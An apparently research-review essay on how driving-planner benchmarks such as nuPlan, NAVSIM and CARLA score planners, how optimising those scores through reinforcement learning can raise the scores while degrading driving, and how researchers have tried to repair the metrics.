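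Rules alone do not guarantee a high score either. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* combines four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing speed and position along it. On Val14 with replayed traffic, the sixteen textbook planners score between 75 and 90, so the worst is no better than the plain IDM lane follower. Three of the four speed methods work best on the route centerline from the map. Paths found by search tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises.

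The best of the sixteen is a textbook planner that samples smooth curves around the route centerline and picks the collision-free one with the lowest cost. It uses its own costs instead of a copy of nuPlan's score, and comes within three points of PDM-Closed. This suggests that PDM-Closed gains little from copying the score, although the textbook planner's cost weights were chosen by a random search against the official score on 84 training scenarios.

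### The controller

The simulator's tracking controller also affects the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human drives of Val14 with three controllers. The drives scored 93.5 with the standard controller, 96.2 with a more accurate one, and 96.4 with one that moves the car exactly along the recorded path. The standard controller therefore accounts for almost three of the points the human drives lost.

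A planner that outputs a path is subject to this error unless it can predict it. PDM-Closed does so by running its own copy of the controller, while CaRL avoids the problem by choosing acceleration and steering directly. Some of PDM-Closed's apparent advantage in driving therefore comes from modelling the simulator better. Mosaic scores 95.6 on Val14, less than a point below the exact human drive, so the benchmark has little room left to separate good planners.

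### How much each explanation accounts for

The learned planners of 2023 trail PDM-Closed almost entirely because they are weaker planners. UrbanDriver, for example, scores 42 points lower on Val14 with replayed traffic and 39 points lower with IDM traffic, and the gap would be similar if the score counted only the gates and progress.

Traffic matters more for the better imitators that came later. PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 8 points with replayed traffic and by 16 with IDM traffic, and it leads Diffusion Planner by 3 and 9. Half to two thirds of its lead in IDM traffic therefore depends on the traffic model. In nuPlan-R, learned traffic removes about three quarters of the lead over Diffusion Planner on Test14-random. Where only two or three points of the lead remain, the cautious terms in the score can explain most of them, but the controller may account for some.

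The scoring rule and the choice of scenarios explain why PDM-Closed lost almost no points by not changing lanes. Stronger planners have since outscored it, but more realistic traffic did not reveal its inability to change lanes. In nuPlan-R, where other vehicles change lanes and cut in, PDM-Closed still scores 91 on Test14-random, one point less than it does among IDM drivers.

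## What happens when a driving score becomes the target?

PDM-Closed chooses among its proposals with a near copy of nuPlan's score, and some newer planners train on scores of this kind. The score can then rise without the driving getting better. This general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form is more likely if the measure is occasionally very far off.

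*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the law can operate. These apply to a planner like PDM-Closed to different degrees.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the option with the highest measure also favours one with a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This variant applies to PDM-Closed because its internal score depends on a crude traffic forecast, and the winning proposal is more likely than the others to be one for which the forecast was too favourable. More proposals should make this worse, which may be why PDM-Closed scored one to two points lower on Val14 with 60 proposals than with 15.

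Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the measure worked. For example, nuPlan's comfort limits come from human driving and may be a poor way to judge a path that no human would drive. PDM-Closed mostly avoids this problem because all its proposals are ordinary lane following at different speeds. A neural network trained on the score can produce much stranger plans.

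Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure without getting closer to the goal behind it, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching more. PDM-Closed's emergency brake is partly a case of this, because stopping just before an impact protects the score even if the collision still happens.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. PDM-Closed has no such goals, but competition entrants do, and the winning team's method for detecting open-loop tests comes close to this variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, also expected no adversarial effects because its models were not capable enough to produce them.

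PDM-Closed's missing lane changes are harder to classify. nuPlan's score gave little credit for lane changes even before anyone optimised it, so there was no good relationship between the score and lane changing for optimisation to break down. The nearest match in Manheim and Garrabrant is a case in which the goal has several causes and the measure covers only some of them, so selecting on the measure does not improve the others.

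### From PDM-Closed's internal score to the PDM Score

In 2024, Dauner, Hallgarten and others released NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners that work from camera images and lidar instead of finished labels. It uses 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings. The planner sees a scene once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A controller and vehicle model like nuPlan's then follow this trajectory while the other road users replay their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) names its metric the PDM Score, after the planner that first used it to judge its own proposals:

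$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NAVSIM's score uses the same weights as PDM-Closed's internal score but drops the driving-direction gate. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they left out the sub-scores for driving direction and speeding because these had technical problems or made little difference. Since version 1.1, NAVSIM has computed the driving-direction sub-score again but given it no weight.

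The progress term also changed. nuPlan divides the planner's distance by the human's. NAVSIM instead runs PDM-Closed's search on the same scene and uses the result, $d_{\text{PDM}}$, as an estimate of how far a car could safely get. For a planner that passes both gates and covers a distance $d$,

$$EP = \frac{d}{\max(d,\; d_{\text{PDM}})}.$$

If neither distance exceeds five metres, any plan that passes the gates gets full marks for progress.

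nuPlan measured progress against a human driver who could change lanes, whereas NAVSIM measures it against PDM-Closed, a planner that cannot. Waiting behind the delivery truck, as PDM-Closed does, now earns full marks, so overtaking cannot gain any points. But PDM-Closed often makes more progress than human drivers, who average only 88 out of 100 for progress on NAVSIM's training scenes. A planner can therefore often gain points by driving faster than people do.

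*NAVSIM* calls its choice of weights robust because the top three entries in its 2024 challenge would keep their ranks if all the weights were equal. This shows that the score ranks existing planners consistently, but it is weaker evidence about planners trained to maximise the score. Such planners are now common. *FlowR2A* (2026), for instance, uses the PDM Score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the result. *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the score measures one proposed trajectory against a fixed future, not how a planner drives over a longer time among road users who react to it.

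### Three blind spots

Zhu and colleagues examined what happens to driving when planners optimise the PDM Score. They describe scoring as a chain of steps,

$$\bar{S}(u) = G(h(m(T(u)))),$$

where $u$ is the trajectory the planner requests, $T$ the controller and vehicle model that carry it out, $m$ the measurements taken of the resulting drive, $h$ the conversion of measurements into sub-scores, and $G$ the formula that combines them. A difference between two trajectories can disappear at several of these steps. The team looked at three blind spots: behaviour that the formula omits, differences that a threshold hides, and movements that the controller smooths away.

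They tested omission using the missing driving-direction term. They took trajectories that follow the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing their speed. They kept only pairs in which both versions passed the gates, covered nearly the same distance and had the same scores for TTC and comfort. This left 42 matched pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but their average score differed from that of the unshifted cars by only 0.002 points out of 100. If driving direction had been a gate, the difference would have been 80 points.

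An optimiser can find this gap without any retraining. TOAD searches for better trajectories while the planner is driving, using a prediction of the PDM Score. After one round of search on a set of difficult scenes, the candidate with the highest predicted score gained 0.8 points on the real score, but its driving-direction score fell from 94 to 91. When choosing which trajectory to drive, TOAD also penalises discomfort and large departures from the original plan, which kept the driving-direction score at 93 after ten rounds.

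The comfort term shows the effect of thresholds. Only 410 of 291,504 drives (0.14%) failed it. No drive can fail one of its six checks, because the vehicle model always outputs zero sideways acceleration. On the difficult scenes, the comfort measurement closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit, so a planner could drive much less smoothly without losing a point. The planner DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate trajectories per scene, and in 274 of 450 scenes several of them tied for the best score. On average, 147 candidates shared first place, some nearly straight and others wobbling from side to side.

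The controller also hides roughness in the plans. Reinforcement learning raised the peak acceleration in the plans of ReCogDrive-2B, another planner, from 1.1 to 2.8 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive v2's plans, they removed at least 70% of the wobble, but the average score changed by less than a point. Steadying a rough plan is part of a controller's job, as they acknowledge, but it means the score measures the planner and controller together, and a planner can come to depend on that particular controller.

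### Before and after training on the score

These experiments show that driving could get worse without the score falling. To see whether it does, the team compared released planners before and after optimisation. ReCogDrive (in two sizes), Qwen-Drive and NoRD each have a version that imitates human driving and a version further trained by reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used the PDM Score as their reward. Qwen-Drive used slightly different weights and added a reward for staying close to the human's path. For DiffusionDrive, the comparison is between the imitation-trained version 1 and version 2, which added reinforcement learning. The results on NAVSIM's main test set of about 12,000 scenes are:

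| Planner | PDM Score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) | Gap between plan and drive (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
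| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next. The last column gives the largest distance between the requested path and the one the simulated car drove. Lane keeping fails if the car is more than half a metre from the route's centerline for about two seconds outside intersections. It belongs to NAVSIM's later, extended score but not to the PDM Score. (Qwen-Drive's change in driving direction and NoRD's in the last column are too small to be statistically reliable.)

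DiffusionDrive and both sizes of ReCogDrive gained three to four points, but their results on every other measure in the table got worse. Their heading jitter more than doubled, and DiffusionDrive's tripled. The fall in lane keeping is the hardest change to judge, since a car that changes lanes for a good reason also fails that test. The increases in driving against traffic and zigzagging are harder to excuse. Qwen-Drive is a milder case. Its steering barely changed, but the speeds in its plans became much more uneven, and the simulated car followed its plans a little more closely.

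NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose by almost 11 points and its driving improved on nearly every measure. It had more room for improvement, since the imitation version failed a gate in 18% of scenes and the optimised version in 8%. NoRD also chooses from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving, so it cannot produce a zigzag that no human drove. Zhu and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the improvement, but nobody has tested it by training NoRD without the list.

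### Gains that depend on the controller

In NAVSIM the planner makes only one plan, so a bad plan cannot affect the next one. The team therefore also ran the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves and lets the planner replan every half second for four seconds. They used 288 scenes, drawn from those in which another planner had failed. In one condition, NAVSIM's controller and vehicle model carried out the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly along the requested trajectory. The PDM Scores before and after optimisation were:

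| Planner | With NAVSIM's controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58 → 80 | 69 → 45 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 63 → 79 | 69 → 49 |
| Qwen-Drive | 70 → 83 | 79 → 40 |
| NoRD | 46 → 65 | 52 → 67 |
| TOAD | 84 → 92 | 76 → 85 |

The same training made ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive drive better under one controller and much worse under the other. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with NAVSIM's controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

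The damage seems to build up through replanning. When the researchers kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the full four seconds, changing the controller made almost no difference to the optimised version's score. With replanning, its speed kept rising. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of its plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But half a second later, the new plan usually set a higher speed for that same moment than the old one had. In 196 scenes, all seven revisions were upward, compared with one scene for the imitation version. In one scene, the optimised version sped up from 5 to 17 m/s and left the road at a junction, where the imitation version stopped and then drove on safely.

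With NAVSIM's controller, the average upward revision was 0.6 m/s instead of 2.2. One explanation is that this controller damps sudden requests, so the planner never learned to avoid them in training, but the team did not isolate this effect. A real car cannot follow every path exactly, so playback is no more realistic than NAVSIM's controller, and the results do not show that the optimised planners would crash on a real road. They do show that a gain under one simulated controller may be a loss under another, which NAVSIM's score alone would not reveal.

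### Plan-R1 on nuPlan

The PDM Score leaves out parts of nuPlan's score and covers only four seconds, so the same problems might not occur in nuPlan itself. The best test of this so far is Plan-R1. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, first trained a network to predict how human drivers move, and then used reinforcement learning to correct their bad habits. They had found speeding in more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes. Their reward multiplies gates for collisions and leaving the road by

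$$\frac{5\,TTC + 2\,SC + 2\,C + EP}{10}.$$

Progress makes up a tenth of this sum, compared with five sixteenths in nuPlan's score. Judging by the weights alone, the reward should encourage even more caution. A separate penalty keeps the planner close to the original human-like network.

Tang and colleagues found that the training algorithm can distort the priorities built into a reward. The standard method samples a group of possible drives for each scene and converts each drive's reward $R$ into $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so their drives differed only in things like comfort. Dividing by a small $\sigma$ magnified these differences until they counted about as much as a crash did in other groups. The team replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed constant, so crashes kept their greater weight.

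Zhu and colleagues ran Plan-R1 on Val14 before and after reinforcement learning:

| Quantity | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score | 85.5 → 88.9 | 81.0 → 87.7 |
| Drivable area | 94.2 → 98.4 | 94.8 → 98.1 |
| No at-fault collision | 95.6 → 95.3 | 93.4 → 94.4 |
| Ego progress | 90.8 → 92.3 | 85.1 → 89.5 |
| Speed-limit compliance | 98.0 → 99.6 | 98.2 → 99.6 |
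| Comfort | 99.9 → 99.7 | 99.6 → 98.7 |
| Peak jerk along the direction of travel (m/s³) | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 1.05 |

Most of the changes in Plan-R1 are real improvements. The car leaves the road less often, speeds less and gets farther, and its plans are steadier. Collision results did not change reliably in either kind of traffic. But peak jerk rose by 18% with non-reactive traffic and 24% with reactive traffic. The new peaks are still only about a quarter of the 4.13 m/s³ limit, so the comfort score barely changed and passengers might hardly notice. Plan-R1 therefore confirms that nuPlan's thresholds can hide a change for the worse, though this one is small next to the gains.

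### A reward rebuilt around nuPlan's weights

Jaeger and colleagues trained their planner, CaRL, with two different rewards, which allows a more direct comparison. The standard reward is for distance covered, reduced by multiplicative penalties for faults. The tuned reward is instead a sum of progress, time to collision (TTC), speed-limit compliance and comfort, using nuPlan's weights.

The tuned version scores 2.6 points higher with non-reactive traffic and 2.5 points higher with reactive traffic. With non-reactive traffic, comfort rose from 89 to 97, which adds about one point to the total score, and progress rose from 94 to 96. The collision sub-score did not improve. The tuned version also trained for twice as long, so the new reward may not account for all of the gain.

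In preliminary experiments in CARLA, a simulator with longer routes and staged hazards, this kind of reward made the driving worse. Jaeger and colleagues publish no figures for those experiments, but they explain that a parked car collects almost all the reward for TTC, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Together, these terms outweigh progress 11 to 5. A planner that starts to move risks losing that reward before it has learned to drive well, so training can get stuck with a planner that stays parked.

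nuPlan hides this problem because each training scene starts with the car at the human driver's speed. The planner has to drive from the first moment, and if it stops, a replayed vehicle may run into it. The team recommends the tuned reward only for getting the highest possible score on nuPlan.

The researchers measured a similar failure in CARLA with the older reward with which some planners had learned to wait at green lights. That reward also adds up separate terms. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. When the researchers quadrupled the data in each training update, the score with the older reward fell from 34 to 2 because the planner stayed still on many routes. With their own distance-based reward, the score rose from 21 to 38. These results support their explanation, although the older reward's terms differed from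 nuPlan's.

### Faster, rougher or slower

Most of the results do not fit the idea that optimising a driving score makes planners timid, although the parked cars in CARLA do. Plan-R1 and the tuned CaRL both made more progress than before, even though Plan-R1's reward gave progress little weight. On NAVSIM's test set, Qwen-Drive's plans became 0.1 m/s faster on average. In the earlier playback runs, it finished more than 2 m/s above its starting speed in 249 scenes, compared with 26 before reinforcement learning.

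ReCogDrive became more erratic after optimisation. In playback, 36% of the smaller version's plans moved forward and then back within the first second, twice the share before. For the larger version, the share rose from 8% to 35%.

NoRD slowed down by 0.16 m/s, but its progress score rose by nine points. A plan that fails a gate gets no credit for progress in NAVSIM, and NoRD now failed fewer gates. In the scenes where it passed, its progress was the same as before. A planner can therefore score higher on progress without driving more boldly, and a lower speed is not proof of excessive caution.

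The reward can also encourage aggressive driving. When Jaeger and colleagues first adapted CaRL to nuPlan, a car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up could earn no more reward. The planners drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. The team corrected this by adding a constant bonus for every moment the car goes without a major infraction, which makes up 60% of the total available reward.

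## Can the scoring rules be repaired?

Most of the faults described so far seem easy to repair by adding a missing term to the score, such as one for wrong-way driving, or by increasing a penalty that is too small. Several research groups have tried such repairs. The test of a repair is which behaviour scores best under the new rule, and often that is still staying in lane.

### More sub-scores

NAVSIM's first score covered only collisions, road edges, progress, time to collision (TTC) and comfort. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) lists problems that this score missed, including broken traffic rules, drifting away from the centerline, and plans that changed from one moment to the next and made the car swing from side to side. It proposed a term for each. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, adopted them for NAVSIM's second version as the extended PDM score:

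$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Driving direction (DDC) is a gate again, and so is obeying traffic lights (TLC). History comfort (HC) checks the planned drive together with the car's recorded past motion, so a sudden jolt at the start of a plan now counts. Extended comfort (EC) compares two successive plans and fails if they differ too much. Lane keeping (LK) has default limits of half a metre and two seconds, according to *CodeWAM* (2026).

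The lane-keeping rule penalises ordinary lane changes. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the car is more than half a metre from both centerlines for the middle 2.5 metres. At a steady sideways speed, it must complete the whole lane change in under 2.8 seconds to stay within the two-second limit. This assumes the software switches to the new lane's centerline. If it keeps measuring from the old one, even a quick change fails once the car has spent two seconds in the new lane. A failure lowers the score by 12.5 points, while nuPlan's original score has no penalty for changing lanes as such.

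Overtaking doesn't earn those points back, because NAVSIM measures progress against PDM-Closed's own search. This still seems true in the second version, where PDM-Closed scores exactly 100 for progress.

Cao and colleagues tried to protect justified manoeuvres with a filter that doesn't penalise a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene. The exact condition is in Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, the documentation of an open-source self-driving project. If the human scores zero on a sub-score, every planner gets full marks for it. Otherwise, the planner keeps its own result. The filter doesn't apply to extended comfort.

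Under this definition, a planner can lose half its score for copying a human who drives around the double-parked van through the oncoming lane. At 15 km/h, the human covers about four metres against the traffic in a second, which earns half marks for driving direction. The filter applies only when the human scores zero, so the planner is penalised. If the human had driven faster than 22 km/h, the sub-score would have been zero and the planner would have lost nothing.

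The filter also judges planners by what the human driver did. A planner that passes the truck safely is still penalised for leaving the lane if the human stayed behind it. If the human did pass, the filter also excuses a planner that weaves about for no reason. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe. Two versions of the filter are also in use. *Vault* (2026) reports scores from the original software and from a corrected version in separate columns, and compares planners only within a column.

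### A second look from a different position

NAVSIM's second version also tests whether a planner can recover from small errors. The planner first makes a four-second plan from a real scene. It then plans again from about twelve other positions near where the human driver ended up, using camera images that the team rendered in advance. The final score multiplies the result of the first stage by a weighted average over the second. A start position $x^i$ has the weight

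$$w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the point the planner reached in the first stage and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. A start half a metre from that point gets 29% of the weight of one exactly there, and a start five metres away gets practically none.

The start positions reach at most two metres to either side of the human's endpoint, but the middle of the next lane is more than three metres away. If the planner changes lanes and the human did not, the second stage therefore tests the planner from positions it never reached. The method can test whether a planner recovers from drifting, but it is poorly suited to evaluating the outcome of a lane change.

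Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89. The first stage alone had a correlation of 0.83. They had to leave out lane keeping, traffic lights and extended comfort, which nuPlan cannot measure in closed loop, so the comparison does not test most of the new terms. It also uses nuPlan's score as the standard, and a method that closely reproduces that score will probably also reward caution.

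PDM-Closed still led the public leaderboard in March 2026. These are the results of seven planners, with sub-scores from the second stage:

| Planner | Drivable area | TTC | Ego progress | Extended score, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | 76 | 76 | 90 | 31.9 |
| RAP | 84 | 80 | 87 | 39.6 |
| ZTRS | 90 | 90 | 64 | 48.1 |
| GuideFlow | 90 | 90 | 78 | 51.5 |
| SimScale | 94 | 93 | 76 | 53.2 |
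| DrivoR | 92 | 91 | 76 | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91 | 87 | 100 | 56.6 |

PDM-Closed has an advantage here because it receives finished labels, while the other six work from sensor data. It does poorly on extended comfort, one of the new terms, scoring only 36 in the first stage and 30 in the second. But extended comfort makes up only an eighth of the weighted mean, so PDM-Closed still ranks first.

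Among the other six, the four with the highest scores make less progress than the two with the lowest. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled example in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*. They kept most of LTFv6 but had it choose its speed by predicted collision risk, and its extended score rose from 31.9 to 38.0. In the second stage, its collision sub-score improved from 80 to 90 while its progress fell from 90 to 79. Slowing down was reasonable for a planner that had been causing collisions in at least a fifth of those scenes.

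The extended score detects some of the damage caused by optimisation, since Zhu and colleagues found no reliable gain for ReCogDrive or Qwen-Drive in the two-stage test. It checks erratic driving better than the original score, but gives planners less incentive to change lanes than nuPlan's score does.

### Pass rates instead of averages

An average score can hide whether a planner fails badly in a few scenarios or loses a little in many. Peng and colleagues therefore added two measures to nuPlan-R. The success rate is the share of scenarios with a closed-loop score above zero. The all-core pass rate is the share in which every core sub-score, such as those for safety, comfort and efficiency, is above 0.5.

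The three measures rank planners differently on Test14-hard with learned traffic:

| Planner | Closed-loop score | Success rate | All-core pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 75.7 | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| PlanTF | 73.4 | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| PDM-Closed | 67.3 | 80.9% | 46.7% |
| Replayed human drive | 85.9 | 91.5% | 78.7% |

PlanTF beats PDM-Closed by six points on the closed-loop score but has a slightly lower success rate. The percentages are consistent with a set of 272 scenarios, so the difference in success rate would be four scenarios. Dividing the closed-loop score by the success rate gives a planner's average score in the scenarios it did not fail outright, which is 92 for PlanTF and 83 for PDM-Closed. The two planners fail outright about equally often, but PDM-Closed loses more points in the remaining scenarios. Peng and colleagues don't report which sub-scores are responsible.

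Optimizing planners for the success rate would encourage even more caution than optimizing them for the closed-loop score. A car succeeds if it covers a fifth of the human's distance without a serious fault, and driving farther doesn't improve its result. If a planner can pass by waiting, it gains nothing by risking a crash.

The all-core pass rate is stricter, but it has the same problem above its threshold. If progress is one of the core sub-scores, a car must cover more than half the human's distance. The lane follower behind the delivery truck covers 78% and passes. A car that drives around the double-parked van at 15 km/h gets exactly 0.5 for driving direction and fails. Pass rates help diagnose how a planner fails, but they leave out most of the differences in progress that nuPlan's average includes.

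### Changing the penalties

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, instead of adding progress to other terms, so a car that never moves scores zero. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

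A car that has already covered most of the route can still gain by stopping. Suppose it has completed a share $x$ without an infraction, and finishing carries a probability $q$ of one collision with a vehicle. It scores $x$ if it stops for good, with no further penalty, and $1 - 0.4q$ on average if it continues. Stopping is therefore better if

$$q > \frac{1-x}{0.4}.$$

With 90% of the route done, stopping gives a higher expected score than continuing if the risk of a collision on the remainder is above 25%. For a bad planner, the best place to stop may come much earlier. If collisions with vehicles happen at random along the route, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per full route, the expected score after a share $x$ of the route is $x\,e^{-0.4\lambda x}$, which peaks at $x = 2.5/\lambda$. A planner that averages five collisions per route would do best to stop halfway, with an expected score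 of 18 points instead of 14 for finishing.

Simulator rules can make stopping less attractive. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, a run ends if the car takes no action for 180 seconds, but the car loses only the rest of the route. Version 2.0 also penalises a car that fails to keep up with nearby traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the factor as 0.70 for each such infraction. Two infractions reduce the score to 49%, slightly less than the 50% that remains after hitting a pedestrian. This discourages slow driving, but few people would consider falling behind traffic twice as bad as hitting a pedestrian once.

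Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes built around difficult situations, instead removed the penalty for slow driving from its driving score and relaxed the time limit. The same planner therefore gets a higher driving score on Bench2Drive than under CARLA's rules. Bench2Drive reports slow driving separately, as "efficiency".

Whether this rewards caution in practice is less clear. On a 48-route variant called Bench2Drive-Speed, SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score and the lowest efficiency of the planners that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared. But among eight planners compared on the main 220 routes, the faster ones generally had higher driving scores. Slow ones often got stuck and left routes unfinished.

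Multiplying by moderate factors can also let a very bad driver keep much of its score. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next point on the route. It scored 49 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, where two widely cited learned planners, UniAD and VAD, scored 53 and 52. nuPlan's collision gate seems worth keeping, because it would give this car a score of zero in any scene where it hit another vehicle.

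### Comfort limits in difficult scenes

Some repairs concern a single measurement, such as comfort. Bench2Drive took its comfort limits from nuPlan, which based them on ordinary human driving. *Comfortably Stuck* reports a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score across eight planners, so planners that drove better tended to score lower on comfort. This may be because Bench2Drive's scenes often require hard braking or a sharp swerve. If so, the limits should depend on the scene.

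The main cause was instead how Bench2Drive calculates comfort. It divides each drive into one-second pieces and reports the share that were comfortable. A stationary car passes every check, so each second it is stuck counts as comfortable. Programming errors made moving cars fail nearly every time. The software assumed ten measurements per second when CARLA records twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates 57 times too high.

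The team first fixed these errors. It then divided each route into 100 equal stretches of road, so that standing still no longer earned anything:

| Planner | Driving score | Time standing still | Original comfort | Errors fixed | Scored by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 38 | 46% | 39 | 79 | 73 |
| VAD | 46 | 48% | 46 | 57 | 37 |
| CaRL | 82 | 25% | 23 | 61 | 72 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87 | 7% | 8 | 24 | 50 |
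| PDM-Lite | 97 | 20% | 23 | 33 | 36 |

Across all eight planners, the original comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. Fixing the coding errors lowered the correlation only to 0.66, because the rule itself rewarded waiting. Scoring by distance lowered it to 0.06.

With the new measure, the correlation between comfort and driving score weakened to −0.42, which could be due to chance. When planners were compared at the same speed, the negative relationship disappeared. Some of that relationship should have remained if difficult scenes forced good drivers to brake harshly, although eight planners are too few to rule out a modest effect. The case for limits that depend on the scene is still reasonable, but the −0.73 correlation is not good evidence for it.

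The corrected measure also favours slow driving, because faster planners produced less comfortable rides. Faster driving is probably less comfortable in real cars too, which is a good reason to report comfort alongside speed.

### The delivery truck under each rule

The delivery truck allows a direct comparison of these repairs. The planner can wait behind the truck or pass it, and waiting costs it 22% of the human's distance. The last column gives the highest risk of a collision with another vehicle at which passing still has the better expected result, assuming no other faults:

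| Scoring rule | Waiting | Passing safely | Highest crash risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan's closed-loop score | 93 | 100 | 6.9% |
| Extended score, if the human also failed lane keeping | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Extended score, if the human stayed in lane | 100 | 87.5 | none, since passing loses points anyway |
| Success rate | pass | pass | 0% |
| All-core pass rate | pass | pass | 0% |
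| CARLA 2.0, if waiting brings one slow-driving penalty | 70 | 100 | 75% |
| Bench2Drive's driving score | 100 | 100 | 0% |

(For the extended score, the figures cover the first stage only and assume that the lane change takes long enough to fail lane keeping. For CARLA and Bench2Drive, they assume that the car finishes its route either way.)

Four of the five alternatives give a planner less reason to pass the truck than nuPlan's original formula does. CARLA's rule gives it a strong reason to pass, but would also favour trying even if three in four attempts ended in a crash. Each rule applies one fixed trade-off to every scene, whether passing is necessary, helpful or pointless.

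### Metrics that depend on the scenario

Karnchanachari and colleagues list "scenario-based metrics" among their plans for nuPlan. Comparisons published since still mostly use the 2023 formula, and nuPlan-R applies the same two new measures to all 14 scenario types. Other groups have carried out parts of the idea. interPlan adjusts its score to the manoeuvre that a scene requires, and the human filter in the extended score varies with the scene, but only through what one driver did there. BehaviorBench, however, applies its strict goal rule to every scene.

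Bench2Drive offers a simpler version. It keeps the same rules everywhere but groups its routes by the skill they test, and reports a success rate for each group. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues added their speed-choosing method to TFv6, a strong learned planner, its overall driving score fell by only 2.4 points, from 94.7 to 92.3. The results by skill changed much more:

| Skill | TFv6 | TFv6 with the new method |
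|---|---|---|
| Merging | 73% | 71% |
| Overtaking | 98% | 78% |
| Emergency braking | 92% | 75% |
| Giving way | 40% | 50% |
| Traffic signs | 89% | 97% |

A loss of 20 percentage points in overtaking barely changes the overall score. Reporting overtaking results separately makes the loss visible without new weights or thresholds, but only because the overtaking routes test overtaking. nuPlan also has results by scenario type, but PDM-Closed scores well over 90 in the lane-change group because those scenes don't require a lane change. To measure lane changing, that group would first need scenes that require it, or a check on whether the planner has to change lanes.

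## What does a high score show about safe or capable driving?

Val14 contains only 4.7 hours of driving, split into 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. PDM-Hybrid, which drives exactly as PDM-Closed does, causes a collision in about 2% of the scenarios, or about 22 collisions, one every 13 minutes. With so few collisions, a planner with a true collision rate anywhere between 1.2% and 3% could plausibly have produced the same count by chance.

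Even a run without collisions would prove little. Suppose that a planner's true collision rate leads to an average of $\lambda$ collisions in a test of this length. If collisions occur independently, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda}$, which falls to 5% at

$$\lambda = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0.$$

A perfect run therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three collisions in 4.7 hours, so the planner could still average one collision every 93 minutes in this kind of driving.

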